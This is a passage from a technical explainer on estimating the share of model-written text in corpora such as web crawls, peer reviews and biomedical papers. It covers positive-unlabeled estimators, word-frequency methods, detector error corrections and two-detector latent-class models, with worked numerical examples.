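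| 0.90 | 1,000 | 705 | 0.705 | 0.274 | 0.979 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 9 | 0.450 | 13.7 | 14.2 |

The total is lowest at 0.70, so the estimated human share is 71.5% and the model-written share is 28.5%. The small error comes from about 60 model-written pages in the top bin. An analyst who took the smallest ratio would choose 0.99 and report that models wrote 55% of the corpus. The expected count in that bin is about 14 corpus pages, and finding only 9 is ordinary chance variation.

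Sample size also affects the choice of bin. With 1,000 pages in each sample and the same proportions, every allowance roughly triples. The threshold of 0.50 then has the lowest total, and the estimated model-written share falls to 25%. With a small sample, the method tends to choose a larger, less pure bin and so underestimates the model-written share.

Garg and colleagues prove that the chance error shrinks with the square root of the sample size and is inversely proportional to the fraction of the reference in the best bin. The guarantee is therefore 40 times weaker if 1% of human pages are of a kind that models never write than if 40% are. When irreducibility fails, *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* relies instead on an assumption about which features are independent within each class, and provides tests of that assumption.

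### Training the classifier along the way

Best Bin Estimation needs a classifier with a pure top bin, and ordinary training can destroy that bin. A large neural network trained to distinguish the reference from the corpus can eventually memorise the corpus and give every document in it a low score, including the human-written ones. A smaller fraction of the corpus then falls in the top bin, so with a human reference the estimated model-written share is too high.

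Garg and colleagues' remedy is to stop treating the most human-looking corpus documents as examples of the other class. Their procedure, Transform-Estimate-Discard or (TED)ⁿ, works as follows:

1. Train the classifier for a while on reference against corpus.
2. Estimate the human share with Best Bin Estimation on held-out data.
3. Set aside that fraction of the training corpus, taking the documents with the most human scores.
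4. Train for one pass on the reference against the remaining documents, then return to step 2.

If the estimated human share is 70% and the corpus has 10,000 documents, step 3 sets aside 7,000 and treats the other 3,000 as model-written. A more accurate estimate sets aside closer to the right number, which improves the classifier and makes the top bin purer. The first step matters because early estimates of the human share are often close to 1, which would set aside nearly the whole corpus. On one image task, the network learned nothing without the first step.

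The researchers tested the method on images and reviews with known labels. They used one class as the reference and hid the labels of a half-and-half mixture. Each sample held between 500 and 15,000 items. The table gives the average absolute error in the share. "Kernel" is the method of Ramaswamy and colleagues.

| Data | (TED)ⁿ | Best Bin alone | DEDPUL | AlphaMax | Elkan–Noto | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
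| Photographs in two groups of five categories | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.125 | 0.192 | 0.168 |
| Photographs of dogs and cats | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.226 | 0.331 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.029 |
| Handwritten digits, 1 and 7 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| Film reviews, favourable and unfavourable | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.070 | 0.120 | – |

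The film reviews came from IMDb, and the classifier was BERT, a language model from 2018. An error of under one percentage point is excellent. The gap between (TED)ⁿ and the methods that use a fixed classifier is probably wider than it appears in the table, because the researchers used the true labels to choose the best time to stop training for those methods, which no one could do in practice. The kernel method did badly on photographs even after the researchers had compressed each one to 50 numbers.

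In the same paper, the error of (TED)ⁿ on the two groups of categories rose to 0.225 with a simple network that classified the photographs poorly, while DEDPUL's error was 0.138. The researchers also left out high reference shares for the photographs and film reviews because every method gave trivial answers at those shares. A web corpus that is nine-tenths human would seem to be such a case if the reference is human. In all these tests, the researchers drew the reference at random from its class.

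### Use on text from language models

Positive-unlabeled learning was first used in this field to build better detectors for short texts. A very short reply may read the same whoever wrote it, so *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (Tian et al., ICLR 2024) treats short model-written texts as partly unlabelled in training. This keeps the detector from learning to regard ordinary short phrases as signs of a model. The method needs a prior proportion for each length of text, which it gets from a model of text length, so it produces a detector but does not estimate how much of a corpus is model-written.

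Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, applied (TED)ⁿ to sentences from scientific abstracts on arXiv. They had several language models rewrite human abstracts and mixed the rewrites with the originals. Their results suggest that a pure top bin is realistic for this kind of text. Detectors trained on labelled text from a given model almost always caught more than 89% of that model's sentences.

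The experiments also show the benefit of needing no labelled model-written text. A conventional detector trained to detect one model, Llama 3.3, caught only 55% of sentences by another, gpt-oss-120b. (TED)ⁿ, trained on human abstracts and an unlabelled batch that included gpt-oss-120b's sentences, did about as well as or better than a conventional detector trained on labelled examples from that model. These batches were half model-written, so the results don't show how well the method works when the share is 2% or 5%. To estimate shares, Ren and colleagues mainly averaged the detector's scores instead of using the Best Bin ratio.

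There is little other work of this kind. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025), which estimates the share of text that carries a hidden statistical signal from its generator, calls the general problem of estimating a model-written proportion "insufficiently explored". *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a study of papers and their peer reviews, uses a likelihood method based on word frequencies. The chest X-ray paper applies Best Bin Estimation to preference data, but only to get a proportion that its training method needs. It doesn't address who wrote or judged the reports. No published estimate of the model-written share of a web crawl appears to use these estimators.

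### When the reference differs from the corpus

The random-labelling assumption requires the reference to resemble the human part of the corpus in every respect the classifier can detect. A human reference from before 2022 differs from a current crawl in topic, date and page format. A classifier that learns to tell the two apart will use all of these differences, and the estimator cannot separate them from differences in authorship.

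Suppose pages about the pandemic made up 4% of human web text in 2021 and 1% in 2026, nothing else about human writing changed, and models wrote none of the 2026 corpus. The classifier gives pandemic pages the highest scores because they are four times as common in the 2021 reference. With 10,000 pages in each sample, the top bin holds 400 reference pages and 100 corpus pages. The ratio of corpus pages to reference pages is 0.25, and adding the allowance of 0.69 gives a total of 0.94. The bin that contains every page has a total of 1.03. Best Bin Estimation chooses the pandemic pages because their total is lower, and it gives a human share of 25%. The analyst would wrongly conclude that models wrote 75% of the corpus.

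More data wouldn't help, because 0.25 is the true minimum of F/H. In a corpus without model-written text, the false share equals the largest proportional decline of any kind of document between the reference and the corpus. A topic that makes up 4% of the reference can therefore determine the estimate for the whole corpus. A page template that web designers have abandoned, or an advertising notice that sites no longer carry, would have the same effect.

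Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much an unrepresentative reference can raise the error rate of their positive-unlabeled classifier. If the frequency of every kind of document in the reference is within 5% of its proper value, the error rate rises by at most about 10.5 percentage points, given unlimited data and a true anchor set. In the pandemic example, where one kind is four times too common, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that methods for biased references usually need the probability that each individual example would receive a label, or make overly restrictive assumptions. For a web page, that is the probability of appearing in the reference crawl given its content, which nobody knows.

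Ren and colleagues measured the drift in human writing in scientific abstracts, a narrow and fairly stable genre, by pretending that language models had spread after 2010. They trained detectors on abstracts from 2010 and applied them to human abstracts up to 2020. A conventional detector correctly classified 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% of those from 2020. A word-frequency estimator put the model-written share at 2.3% of sentences in 2010 and 15.1% in 2020, although the true share was practically zero in both years. Neither method is a positive-unlabeled one, but both depend on an old human sample as positive-unlabeled estimators do. Web text as a whole has probably changed more than scientific abstracts.

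### Reducing the effect of drift

If the human reference is outdated, researchers can use newly generated model-written text as the reference instead. Ren and colleagues did this by having models rewrite abstracts from the same year as the corpus, which also matched the topics. (TED)ⁿ then correctly classified 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% of those from 2020. On real abstracts from 2023 and 2025, their conventional detectors, trained on 2020 data, estimated a rise in model use more than three times as large as (TED)ⁿ did. Nobody knows the true figure, but the results for 2010 to 2020 favour the lower estimate. However, (TED)ⁿ missed more model-written text with this reference.

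A model-written reference can be unrepresentative too, which usually makes the estimated share too low. In the 2010–2020 test, the reference and the corpus came from the same models and prompts, but an analyst of the web can't arrange that. Suppose models wrote 30% of a corpus, and one in ten of the analyst's generated pages came from a prompt that no web author uses. With 10,000 pages in each sample and otherwise perfect separation, Best Bin Estimation would base its estimate on those pages. Nothing in the corpus resembles them, so the estimated model-written share would be zero.

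*Matching* selects a human reference that resembles the corpus, for instance by comparing each website's current pages with its own pages from before 2022. This removes differences in subject and house style between sites. An analyst has to avoid matching on anything that model authorship changes, such as vocabulary or sentence length. If the reference matched the corpus in every feature, the smallest ratio would be 1 and the estimated model-written share would always be zero.

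*Stratifying* means estimating the share separately within each topic or format, then averaging the results, weighted by each group's size in the corpus. In the pandemic example, old pandemic pages look just like new ones, so both groups correctly give a share of zero. But stratifying leaves small samples in each group. With 400 reference pages and 100 corpus pages, the allowance for chance is already 0.21 when the bin holds the entire group, so even a model-written share of 20% would be hard to tell from zero. Subjects that didn't exist before 2022 have no human reference, so the data place no upper or lower limit on their share.

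To check whether matching or stratifying has removed the drift, an analyst can run the whole procedure on a *placebo*, a corpus from the control period, in which the true share is practically zero. If the real comparison is between crawls from 2021 and 2026, the placebo test could compare crawls from 2016 and 2021. Any model-written share it finds is false, and the size of that share indicates how much drift remains.

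If the same kind of document sets the smallest ratio in both the placebo and the current corpus, the effects of drift and of model-written text multiply, so dividing the current human share by the placebo's corrects for drift. Suppose the placebo gives a human share of 0.90 and the current corpus gives 0.63. The corrected human share is 0.63/0.90, or 0.70, and the model-written share is 30%. Subtracting the placebo's false share from the original estimate would give 27%. The correction also assumes that human writing changed as much after 2021 as it did before. Ren and colleagues point out that people's own writing may be changing because they read so much text from models, and no placebo from before 2022 can include that change.

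## Can the share be read from word frequencies?

Language models use some words far more often than people do. In peer reviews for the 2024 meeting of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, sentences were about 35 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous". An analyst can use such increases to estimate the model-written share without classifying individual reviews, but needs to estimate how often people would have used the word anyway. Without a sample of model-written text as well, the analyst can get only a lower bound.

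### Fitting a mixture of two vocabularies

Liang and colleagues use both a human and a model-written reference. Their method treats each sentence as one item:

1. Collect human text from before ChatGPT. For ICLR, this was about 40,000 reviews from 2018 to 2022.
2. Give a language model the instructions that the human writers received, and collect its output. Here GPT-4 got the papers and the review form.
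3. For each word t on a chosen list, find the fraction of sentences that contain it, h(t) in the human reference and g(t) in the generated one. The list consisted of adjectives, without technical terms.
4. Calculate how probable each sentence in the corpus would be if a person had written it, H(x), and if a model had, G(x).
5. Find the share a that makes the whole corpus most probable.

In step 4, H(x) is the product of h(t) for every listed word in the sentence and 1 − h(t) for every listed word missing from it. G(x) is the same product with g(t). This treats words as independent of each other, which is false but makes the calculation possible. Step 5 maximises the log-likelihood

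ℓ(a) = Σ log[(1 − a)H(xᵢ) + aG(xᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all sentences in the corpus.

Suppose the list has only two words and the corpus has 100,000 sentences. "Crucial" occurs in 2% of human-written sentences and 10% of model-written ones, and "notably" occurs in 1% and 5%.

| Listed words in the sentence | H | G | Sentences in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.0002 | 0.0050 | 116 |
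| "Crucial" only | 0.0198 | 0.0950 | 3,484 |
| "Notably" only | 0.0098 | 0.0450 | 1,684 |
| Neither | 0.9702 | 0.8550 | 94,716 |

The log-likelihood is 649 higher at a share of 10% than at a share of zero, 808 higher at 20% and 690 higher at 30%. It peaks at 20%, and that estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

### How well it works on peer reviews

To test the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human reviews from before ChatGPT with generated ones, which made up a known share of each mix, from 0% to 25%. The estimated share was off by less than 1.8 percentage points for ICLR and for NeurIPS, whose reviews were not in the reference, and by less than 2.4 points for a robotics conference. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests on scientific papers with errors below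 3.5 points.

Light proofreading hardly changes the estimate for reviews, as with scientific abstracts. When ChatGPT corrected only typos and grammar in human reviews, the estimate for ICLR rose from 1.5% to 2.2%. But the estimate does count text that a model worded from a human's ideas. Reviews that a model had expanded from a human reviewer's bullet points counted almost fully as model-written. A mixture with 10% of such reviews gave an estimate of 10.6%, and one with 25% gave 22.7%.

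On real reviews, the estimated share for ICLR rose from 1.6% just before ChatGPT's release to the 10.6% already mentioned. It reached 9.1% at NeurIPS and 16.9% at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, while reviews for the Nature journals showed no significant increase. At ICLR, the share was 13.3% for reviewers who never replied to authors and 3.6% for those who replied at least four times.

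These estimates depend considerably on the word list. For EMNLP reviews, the researchers got 16.9% with adjectives, 11.7% with adverbs, 20.6% with verbs and 25.5% with nouns. The sampling margins were only about half a point, so they greatly understate the uncertainty. Adjectives deserve the most trust because they did best in tests on known mixtures, but no EMNLP reviews from before ChatGPT were available to check the baseline. Liang and colleagues also prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences, but the proof assumes that the analyst knows both word distributions exactly, and adding sentences doesn't correct an error in either distribution.

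### Counting excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) used no reference sample of generated text in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They adapted their method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. For each word in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts, they extended the 2021–2022 trend to 2024 and compared this expected frequency with the actual one.

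"Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. If models worked on a share a of the abstracts, and a word appears in a fraction g of those and a fraction h of the rest, the excess is a(g − h). Since g − h can't exceed 1, the excess can't exceed a, so models must have worked on at least 5.2% of the abstracts.

Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a list raises the lower bound. A list of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "additionally", gave 13.4. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024.

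The method can't establish what caused a word to spread, but earlier changes in vocabulary make language models by far the most likely cause. From 2013 to 2019, no word had an excess above one percentage point. The words that surged during the pandemic were almost all subject words, such as "respiratory". In 2024, the excess words were almost all style words, mostly verbs, and they appeared in papers on every subject.

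Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tightened the bound. Let f be the fraction of documents in the corpus with at least one marker word, and h the fraction expected from people alone. Then

a ≥ (f − h)/(1 − h) = 1 − (1 − f)/(1 − h).

For example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33%. The simple excess is 17 points, but the new bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

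The right-hand form applies the lower bound that any human reference gives, one minus the ratio F/H, to documents without a marker word. If models always left at least one marker word in a paper they edited, these documents would be an anchor set and the bound would equal the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore try longer and longer word lists, discard those with a large standard error, and use the highest remaining bound as the estimate. In simulations with 100,000 documents a year, the estimate was always within two percentage points of the true share, but human vocabulary did not change in those simulations.

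### Estimates for scientific papers

Earlier figures were much lower. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) collects estimates of 7% to 16% for papers published in 2024 across all the sciences. For computer-science preprints, the mixture method gave up to 17.5% in January 2024 and 22% that September.

Holzwarth and colleagues applied their tighter method to 1.2 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research:

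| Share with signs of model use | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Random 255-word passages from full papers | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

The 89% and 40% figures differ because the first is a share of papers and the second is a share of passages. A long paper gives its writers many chances to use a chatbot, and one edited paragraph is enough for the whole paper to count. Short passages also have less room for a marker word, so 40% may be too low for passages.

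The share of sentences is lower still. Zheng and colleagues applied the mixture method to PubMed Central papers and estimated that an average of 19% of sentences were model-written in 2025, up from 5% in 2021. If we treat the 5% as false positives, the 2025 figure falls to about 15%. That is compatible with models being used on 77% of papers if they wrote about a fifth of the sentences in those papers. The sentence figure is more relevant to training data, but it may be too low because the word probabilities came from earlier work on biology preprints and may not suit newer models.

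Surveys give some outside support for the high share of papers. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of respondents used language models for writing assistance.

### When vocabularies change

People may learn marker words from chatbots and use them in their own writing. In the two-word example, suppose people started using "crucial" in 3% of their sentences instead of 2%, and "notably" in 1.5% instead of 1%. An analyst using the old human reference would then estimate that models wrote about 12% of a corpus written entirely by people.

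The excess-word method is also sensitive to changes in people's own word use when marker words are already common. With one fixed word list, Holzwarth and colleagues found a marker word in 83% of full papers from 2022 and 95% of those from 2025, and estimated a share of 68%. This implies that, without chatbots, they expected about 84% of the 2025 papers to contain a marker word. If that figure had instead been 90%, the share would be 50%.

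Holzwarth and colleagues mention evidence that people have begun to copy chatbots in speech, but also that some writers now avoid words seen as signs of a chatbot. They expect changes in human vocabulary to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing. That assumption seems reasonable for the first years after 2022 but becomes weaker each year.

The models' vocabulary changes too. An old word list will miss text from a model that uses different words, or from a user who asks for a plainer style. The list from 2024 has worked so far, since almost all of its words were still more common than before in 2025 abstracts. But if an estimate stops rising, it can be hard to tell whether people have stopped adopting chatbots or the list has gone out of date. In Liang's dissertation, the estimated share for complaints to a US consumer agency rose from 15.3% in August 2023 to only 17.7% a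 year later, and the share for one press-release service stayed near 24% through most of 2024. For press releases, reference texts from three GPT models gave similar trends, which suggests that the plateau was real, although the newest model gave slightly higher estimates.

### When the generated reference is wrong

An analyst using the mixture method has to assume which model the writers used and how they prompted it. Suppose the writers in the example corpus used a chatbot that writes "crucial" in 6% of sentences and "notably" in 3%, instead of the 10% and 5% in the generated reference. The analyst would estimate a share of about 10% when the true share is 20%. If the words were less common in the reference than in the chatbot's text, the estimate would be too high.

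In tests by Liang and colleagues, changing the prompt had little effect on the estimate, but changing the model had more. When they built the reference with GPT-3.5 and tested it on mixtures containing GPT-4 reviews, the estimate for ICLR was 14.7% when the true share was 10%. On the real ICLR reviews from 2024, the GPT-3.5 reference gave 16.3% instead of 10.6%.

Estimates from different research teams can differ by more than this. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that for computer-science abstracts from early 2024, Liang's team estimated 18% and Geng and Trotta estimated 35%, although both used mixture models. This gap is a good reason to run the mixture method alongside the excess-word method, which doesn't depend on a generated reference.

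### Whose writing is the human benchmark?

Writing styles differed between countries and disciplines long before chatbots. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, measured how much this distorts the mixture method. They sampled up to 2,000 journal papers from 2020 in each of 234 groups, one for each combination of 18 countries or regions and 13 fields, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the abstracts. They used the human and rewritten abstracts to build one pooled benchmark from all the groups and a separate benchmark for each group.

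As a placebo test, the researchers applied both benchmarks to papers from 2021, when the true share was practically zero. Both gave an average estimate between 4% and 5%, but the group estimates had a standard deviation of 5.2 points with the pooled benchmark, against 1.6 points with separate benchmarks. The pooled benchmark gave less than 1% for mathematics and physics but 17% for economics and management, and also for the arts, humanities and education. Papers from the United States averaged 9%, and those from Russia about 1% or less. The skewed pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the group labels at random, so sampling error did not cause it.

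A false share of 17% can be larger than the true share. Suppose the pooled benchmark gives 30% for each of two fields in 2025, and in 2021 it gave a false share of 17% for the first and 1% for the second. If human style has not changed since 2021, the true shares in 2025 are (0.30 − 0.17)/0.83 = 16% and (0.30 − 0.01)/0.99 = 29%.

Wu and Yao found that the pooled benchmark overestimated model use in English-speaking countries in 2025 and underestimated it in Russia, Brazil and Japan, compared with the separate benchmarks. They claim to show only the direction of the bias, because the separate benchmarks may also be wrong.

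This affects comparisons in other studies. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists...* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of model-written sentences in biomedical papers rose from 3.8% to 19.3% for non-English-speaking countries between 2021 and 2024, and from 5.7% to 17.1% for English-speaking ones. The higher starting point for English-speaking countries fits the placebo result. Comparing the increases, 15.5 and 11.4 percentage points, removes much of this problem.

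Holzwarth and colleagues compare each group of countries with its own past and find a larger gap for 2025, 37% of papers in mainly English-speaking countries against 72% elsewhere. Part of that gap may come from editing. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting a chatbot's unnatural words, which would hide their use of it.

### Choosing between word counts and a detector

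Word frequencies are most useful when the collection is large and in one genre, human text of known date is available from the same kind of writer, and individual documents don't need to be labeled. Peer reviews and biomedical papers meet these conditions. The analyst can see which words produce the estimate and run a placebo test on older text. The detectors in Liang and colleagues' comparison needed more than ten million times as much computation per sentence as the mixture method.

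The word-frequency method's advantage in accuracy over detectors is less certain today. Newer detectors are better, and the comparison used raw flag rates without correcting for the detectors' known errors. In that comparison, one detector flagged about 99% of peer-review sentences as model-written whatever the true share, and another flagged almost none.

A detector is the better choice for filtering a corpus or for a small sample. With 1,000 sentences, the word-frequency estimate in the two-word example would have a standard error of about six percentage points, though a longer word list would reduce it. A detector is also easier to use on a general web crawl, because the word-frequency method would need separate human benchmarks for shops, forums and news sites, and the mix of sites changes from one crawl to the next. Annotation tasks that began after 2022 may have no human benchmark.

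## How is a detector's flag rate turned into a share?

A detector misses some model-written texts and wrongly flags some human ones, so the fraction it flags rarely equals the share that models wrote. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and researchers now apply it to text.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

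Let r be the flag rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The detector flags model-written text at rate s and human text at rate f, so

r = as + (1 − a)f.

This is the mixture equation again, with "the detector flags it" as the feature. Subtracting f from both sides gives r − f = a(s − f), and therefore

a = (r − f)/(s − f).

In the earlier example of 1,000 rooftops, the classifier counted 125 solar panels when there were 100. The formula gives (0.125 − 0.03)/(0.98 − 0.03), which is exactly 10%.

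Suppose a detector flags 12% of a corpus. The share depends on its error rates:

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 11.7% |
| 1% | 72% | 15.5% |
| 4.5% | 95% | 8.3% |
| 4.5% | 72% | 11.1% |

In the last row, both error rates are high, but the errors nearly cancel out. The two middle rows have the same flag rate, but their estimated shares differ by almost a factor of two.

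A small error in the false-positive rate f changes the estimated share a by about (1 − a)/(s − f) times the error, where s is the detector's sensitivity. A small error in s changes the estimate by about a/(s − f) times the error. The false-positive rate therefore matters far more when models wrote little of the corpus, and sensitivity becomes important as the share grows.

### Small denominators and impossible shares

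Dividing by s − f also magnifies sampling error. If the error rates are known exactly, the standard error of the share is

√(r(1 − r)/n) / (s − f),

where n is the number of texts. With 10,000 texts and a flag rate of 12%, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points for a detector with 95% sensitivity and 1% false positives. For one with 15% sensitivity and 5% false positives, it is 3.2 points. If s equals f, the detector flags the same fraction of any corpus, and its flag rate contains no information about the share.

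Analysts usually have to estimate the error rates too, which adds uncertainty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a health survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. A study of model-written text that used a small sample of human-written text as its control would have the same weakness.

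The formula can also return impossible values. If a detector with 4.5% false positives and 95% sensitivity flags only 3% of a corpus, the estimated share is −1.7%. The estimate is above 100% when the flag rate exceeds the assumed sensitivity. Edwards and colleagues read such results as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the corpus. Chance can also produce them, since a corpus with no model-written text will give a negative estimate about half the time. An analyst who replaces negative estimates with zero and then averages over many groups of documents will overstate the share.

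### Kinds of detector

*Trained classifiers* learn from texts labelled as written by humans or by models. Pangram is a commercial classifier, and its developer has also released EditLens, a set of free models trained to distinguish human, model-edited and fully generated text.

*Perplexity-ratio* methods don't need labelled examples. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Model-written text tends to have low perplexity, but human text on a familiar subject can too. To account for this, Binoculars, the best-known of these methods, uses two related language models. It divides the text's perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how badly one model predicts the other's predictions. Binoculars flags text with a low ratio because it is more predictable than its subject would explain.

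General-purpose chatbots can now detect model-written text if asked to. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compares them with dedicated detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 benchmarks. One of its authors works for the developer of Pangram, a detector in the comparison. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully generated texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. At error rates like these, the correction hardly matters, since a flag rate of 12% becomes a share of 12.4%.

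These results are for fairly clean documents averaging about 750 words. Desai and colleagues left messy web text out of the human sample, such as machine-translated spam and old pages with model-written summaries appended. They put the price of Pangram 4.1 at $376 per 1,000 documents, so five million documents of the same average length would cost about $1.9 million. Partly because of this cost, studies of large corpora often rely on free detectors with higher error rates.

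### Length, language and editing

Short texts give a detector little evidence. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested Binoculars on passages from two small open models, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of human passages. Binoculars caught 59% of model-written passages at 200 tokens, 22% at 50 tokens and 11% at 10 tokens. The correction roughly doubles any error in the flag rate at 200 tokens and multiplies it by about 18 at 10 tokens.

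The false-positive rate also changes with passage length if the threshold stays fixed. A score averaged over fewer tokens varies more, so more human passages cross the threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan show that, if the average human score doesn't depend on length, a threshold that gives 1% false positives at 200 tokens gives 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50. A Binoculars threshold set for 5% false positives at 200 tokens wrongly flagged 29% of human passages at 10 tokens. With a simpler score, the average log-likelihood of the words, the rate instead fell to 1%, because human passages looked less predictable when they were short. Error rates measured on long articles therefore may not hold for comments or product descriptions.

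Most detectors do worse outside English. On the same non-English benchmark, Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 15% for Binoculars, 36% for an open EditLens model and 71% for Pangram 4. The benchmark's model-written texts came from 2023-era models. On newer texts in 24 languages, Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught more than 80% of the model-written ones, though it did worse in languages such as Tamil and Amharic.

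A detector's error rates on edited text depend on what counts as model-written. Rajendhran and colleagues report that Pangram 4 flagged 55% of human essays after a language model had made minor corrections, and 94% after a model had rewritten them without changing the content. Flags on the corrected essays are false positives if those essays count as human, but if they count as model-written, the detector's sensitivity is about 76% on a corpus whose model-written half is split equally between corrected and fully generated essays. Benchmarks differ on how much editing makes a text count as model-written. Desai and colleagues note that Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, while one benchmark includes AI-assisted texts in which a model changed a median of 2% of the words.

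### Where the error rates come from

The false-positive rate is easier to measure, because anyone can run the detector on text from before 2022, the control period. That text should come from the population under study. Visokay and colleagues set their EditLens threshold to give 1% false positives on benchmark texts, but at that threshold EditLens flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. Pangram 4 flagged only two of about 20,000 control pages, and EditLens had flagged neither of them, so the EditLens flags were almost certainly errors.

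The control texts should also be new to the detector, because a detector may make unusually few mistakes on texts it was trained on. *SnapJudge* (2026), which tracks model use in mathematical papers on the preprint server arXiv, checks its detector on papers from 2018, 2019 and 2021. It skips 2020 because most of the detector's training data came from that year.

The false-positive rate depends on both the detector and which of its verdicts count as flags. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled an essay "AI", but the false-positive rate of one, GPTZero, rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts also counted.

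That study could not estimate sensitivity because nobody knew which later applicants had used a model. Researchers usually estimate sensitivity from benchmarks of labelled model-written text, which may differ from the corpus in model, prompt and subject. For the open EditLens model, sensitivity on English text ranged from 66% to 100% across the benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues considered free of overlap with its training data. Including overlapping benchmarks would have raised its average sensitivity on fully generated text from about 72% to 90%, and lowered the estimated share by about a fifth. Binoculars detected 73% of the generated texts in one benchmark, but Visokay and colleagues' analysis of real web pages suggested that its sensitivity there barely differed from its false-positive rate.

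A detector can also lose sensitivity as it goes out of date, as a word list can. Suppose a detector has no false positives and its flag rate falls from 18% to 14.4% in a year. The share could have fallen from 20% to 16% while sensitivity stayed at 90%, or the share could have stayed at 20% while sensitivity fell from 90% to 72%. Testing the detector on new output from current models helps distinguish these cases, but only to the extent that the tester's prompts resemble those used to generate the model-written text in the corpus.

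### Two detectors instead of labels

Using two detectors can provide some of the missing information, because how often they agree depends on how sensitive each one is. A *latent-class model* treats each text's author as unknown and estimates the share and the error rates together from which texts each detector flags. Hui and Walter introduced the standard version in 1980 for medical tests that had no "gold standard" to check them against.

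If two detectors make independent errors, the fraction of texts that both flag is

s₁s₂a + f₁f₂(1 − a).

Similar equations give the fractions that only one detector flags and that neither flags. These four fractions add up to one, so a single corpus provides only three independent numbers. That isn't enough to find five unknowns: the share, two sensitivities and two false-positive rates. A second corpus with a different share adds three numbers and only one unknown, its own share. The analyst then has six equations for six unknowns. Swapping the labels "human" and "model-written" gives a second solution that fits equally well, but the analyst can rule it out by assuming that the detectors do better than chance.

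*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions behind this method. The two populations must differ in prevalence, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the tests must be *conditionally independent*. For text, conditional independence means that one detector missing a model-written text doesn't change the probability that the other misses it, and one detector flagging a human-written text doesn't change the probability that the other flags it. A control corpus from before 2022 makes the problem easier because its model-written share is practically zero, so each detector's flag rate on it directly gives that detector's false-positive rate.

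Conditional independence often fails. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that medical tests may measure the same substance, or may all be more sensitive in severe cases. Similarly, most text detectors easily catch a fully generated article, but a lightly edited one is hard for all of them.

When two detectors tend to miss the same pages, the estimate comes out too low. Suppose models wrote 2,000 of 10,000 pages, and two detectors without false positives catch 70% and 60% of them, flagging 1,400 and 1,200 pages. If their misses are independent, both flag 840 of the same pages, and the estimate is 1,400 × 1,200/840 = 2,000. If their misses instead have a correlation of 0.27, as Visokay and colleagues found for EditLens and Binoculars on one benchmark, both flag about 961, and the estimate falls to about 1,750. The extra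 overlap makes both detectors look more sensitive than they are, so the analyst underestimates how many pages both missed.

Using detectors of different kinds reduces this problem. Pangram 4 and the open EditLens model come from the same developer, and their misses had a correlation of 0.43 on that benchmark. Adding more detectors of the same kind would mostly count the same evidence again.

### How far detection can go in theory

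How well a detector can perform depends on how much the distributions of human and model-written text differ. *Total variation distance*, T, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so s − f can't exceed T.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues derived a related limit in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). They considered the chance that a detector gives a random model-written text a higher score than a random human one, and proved that it is at most

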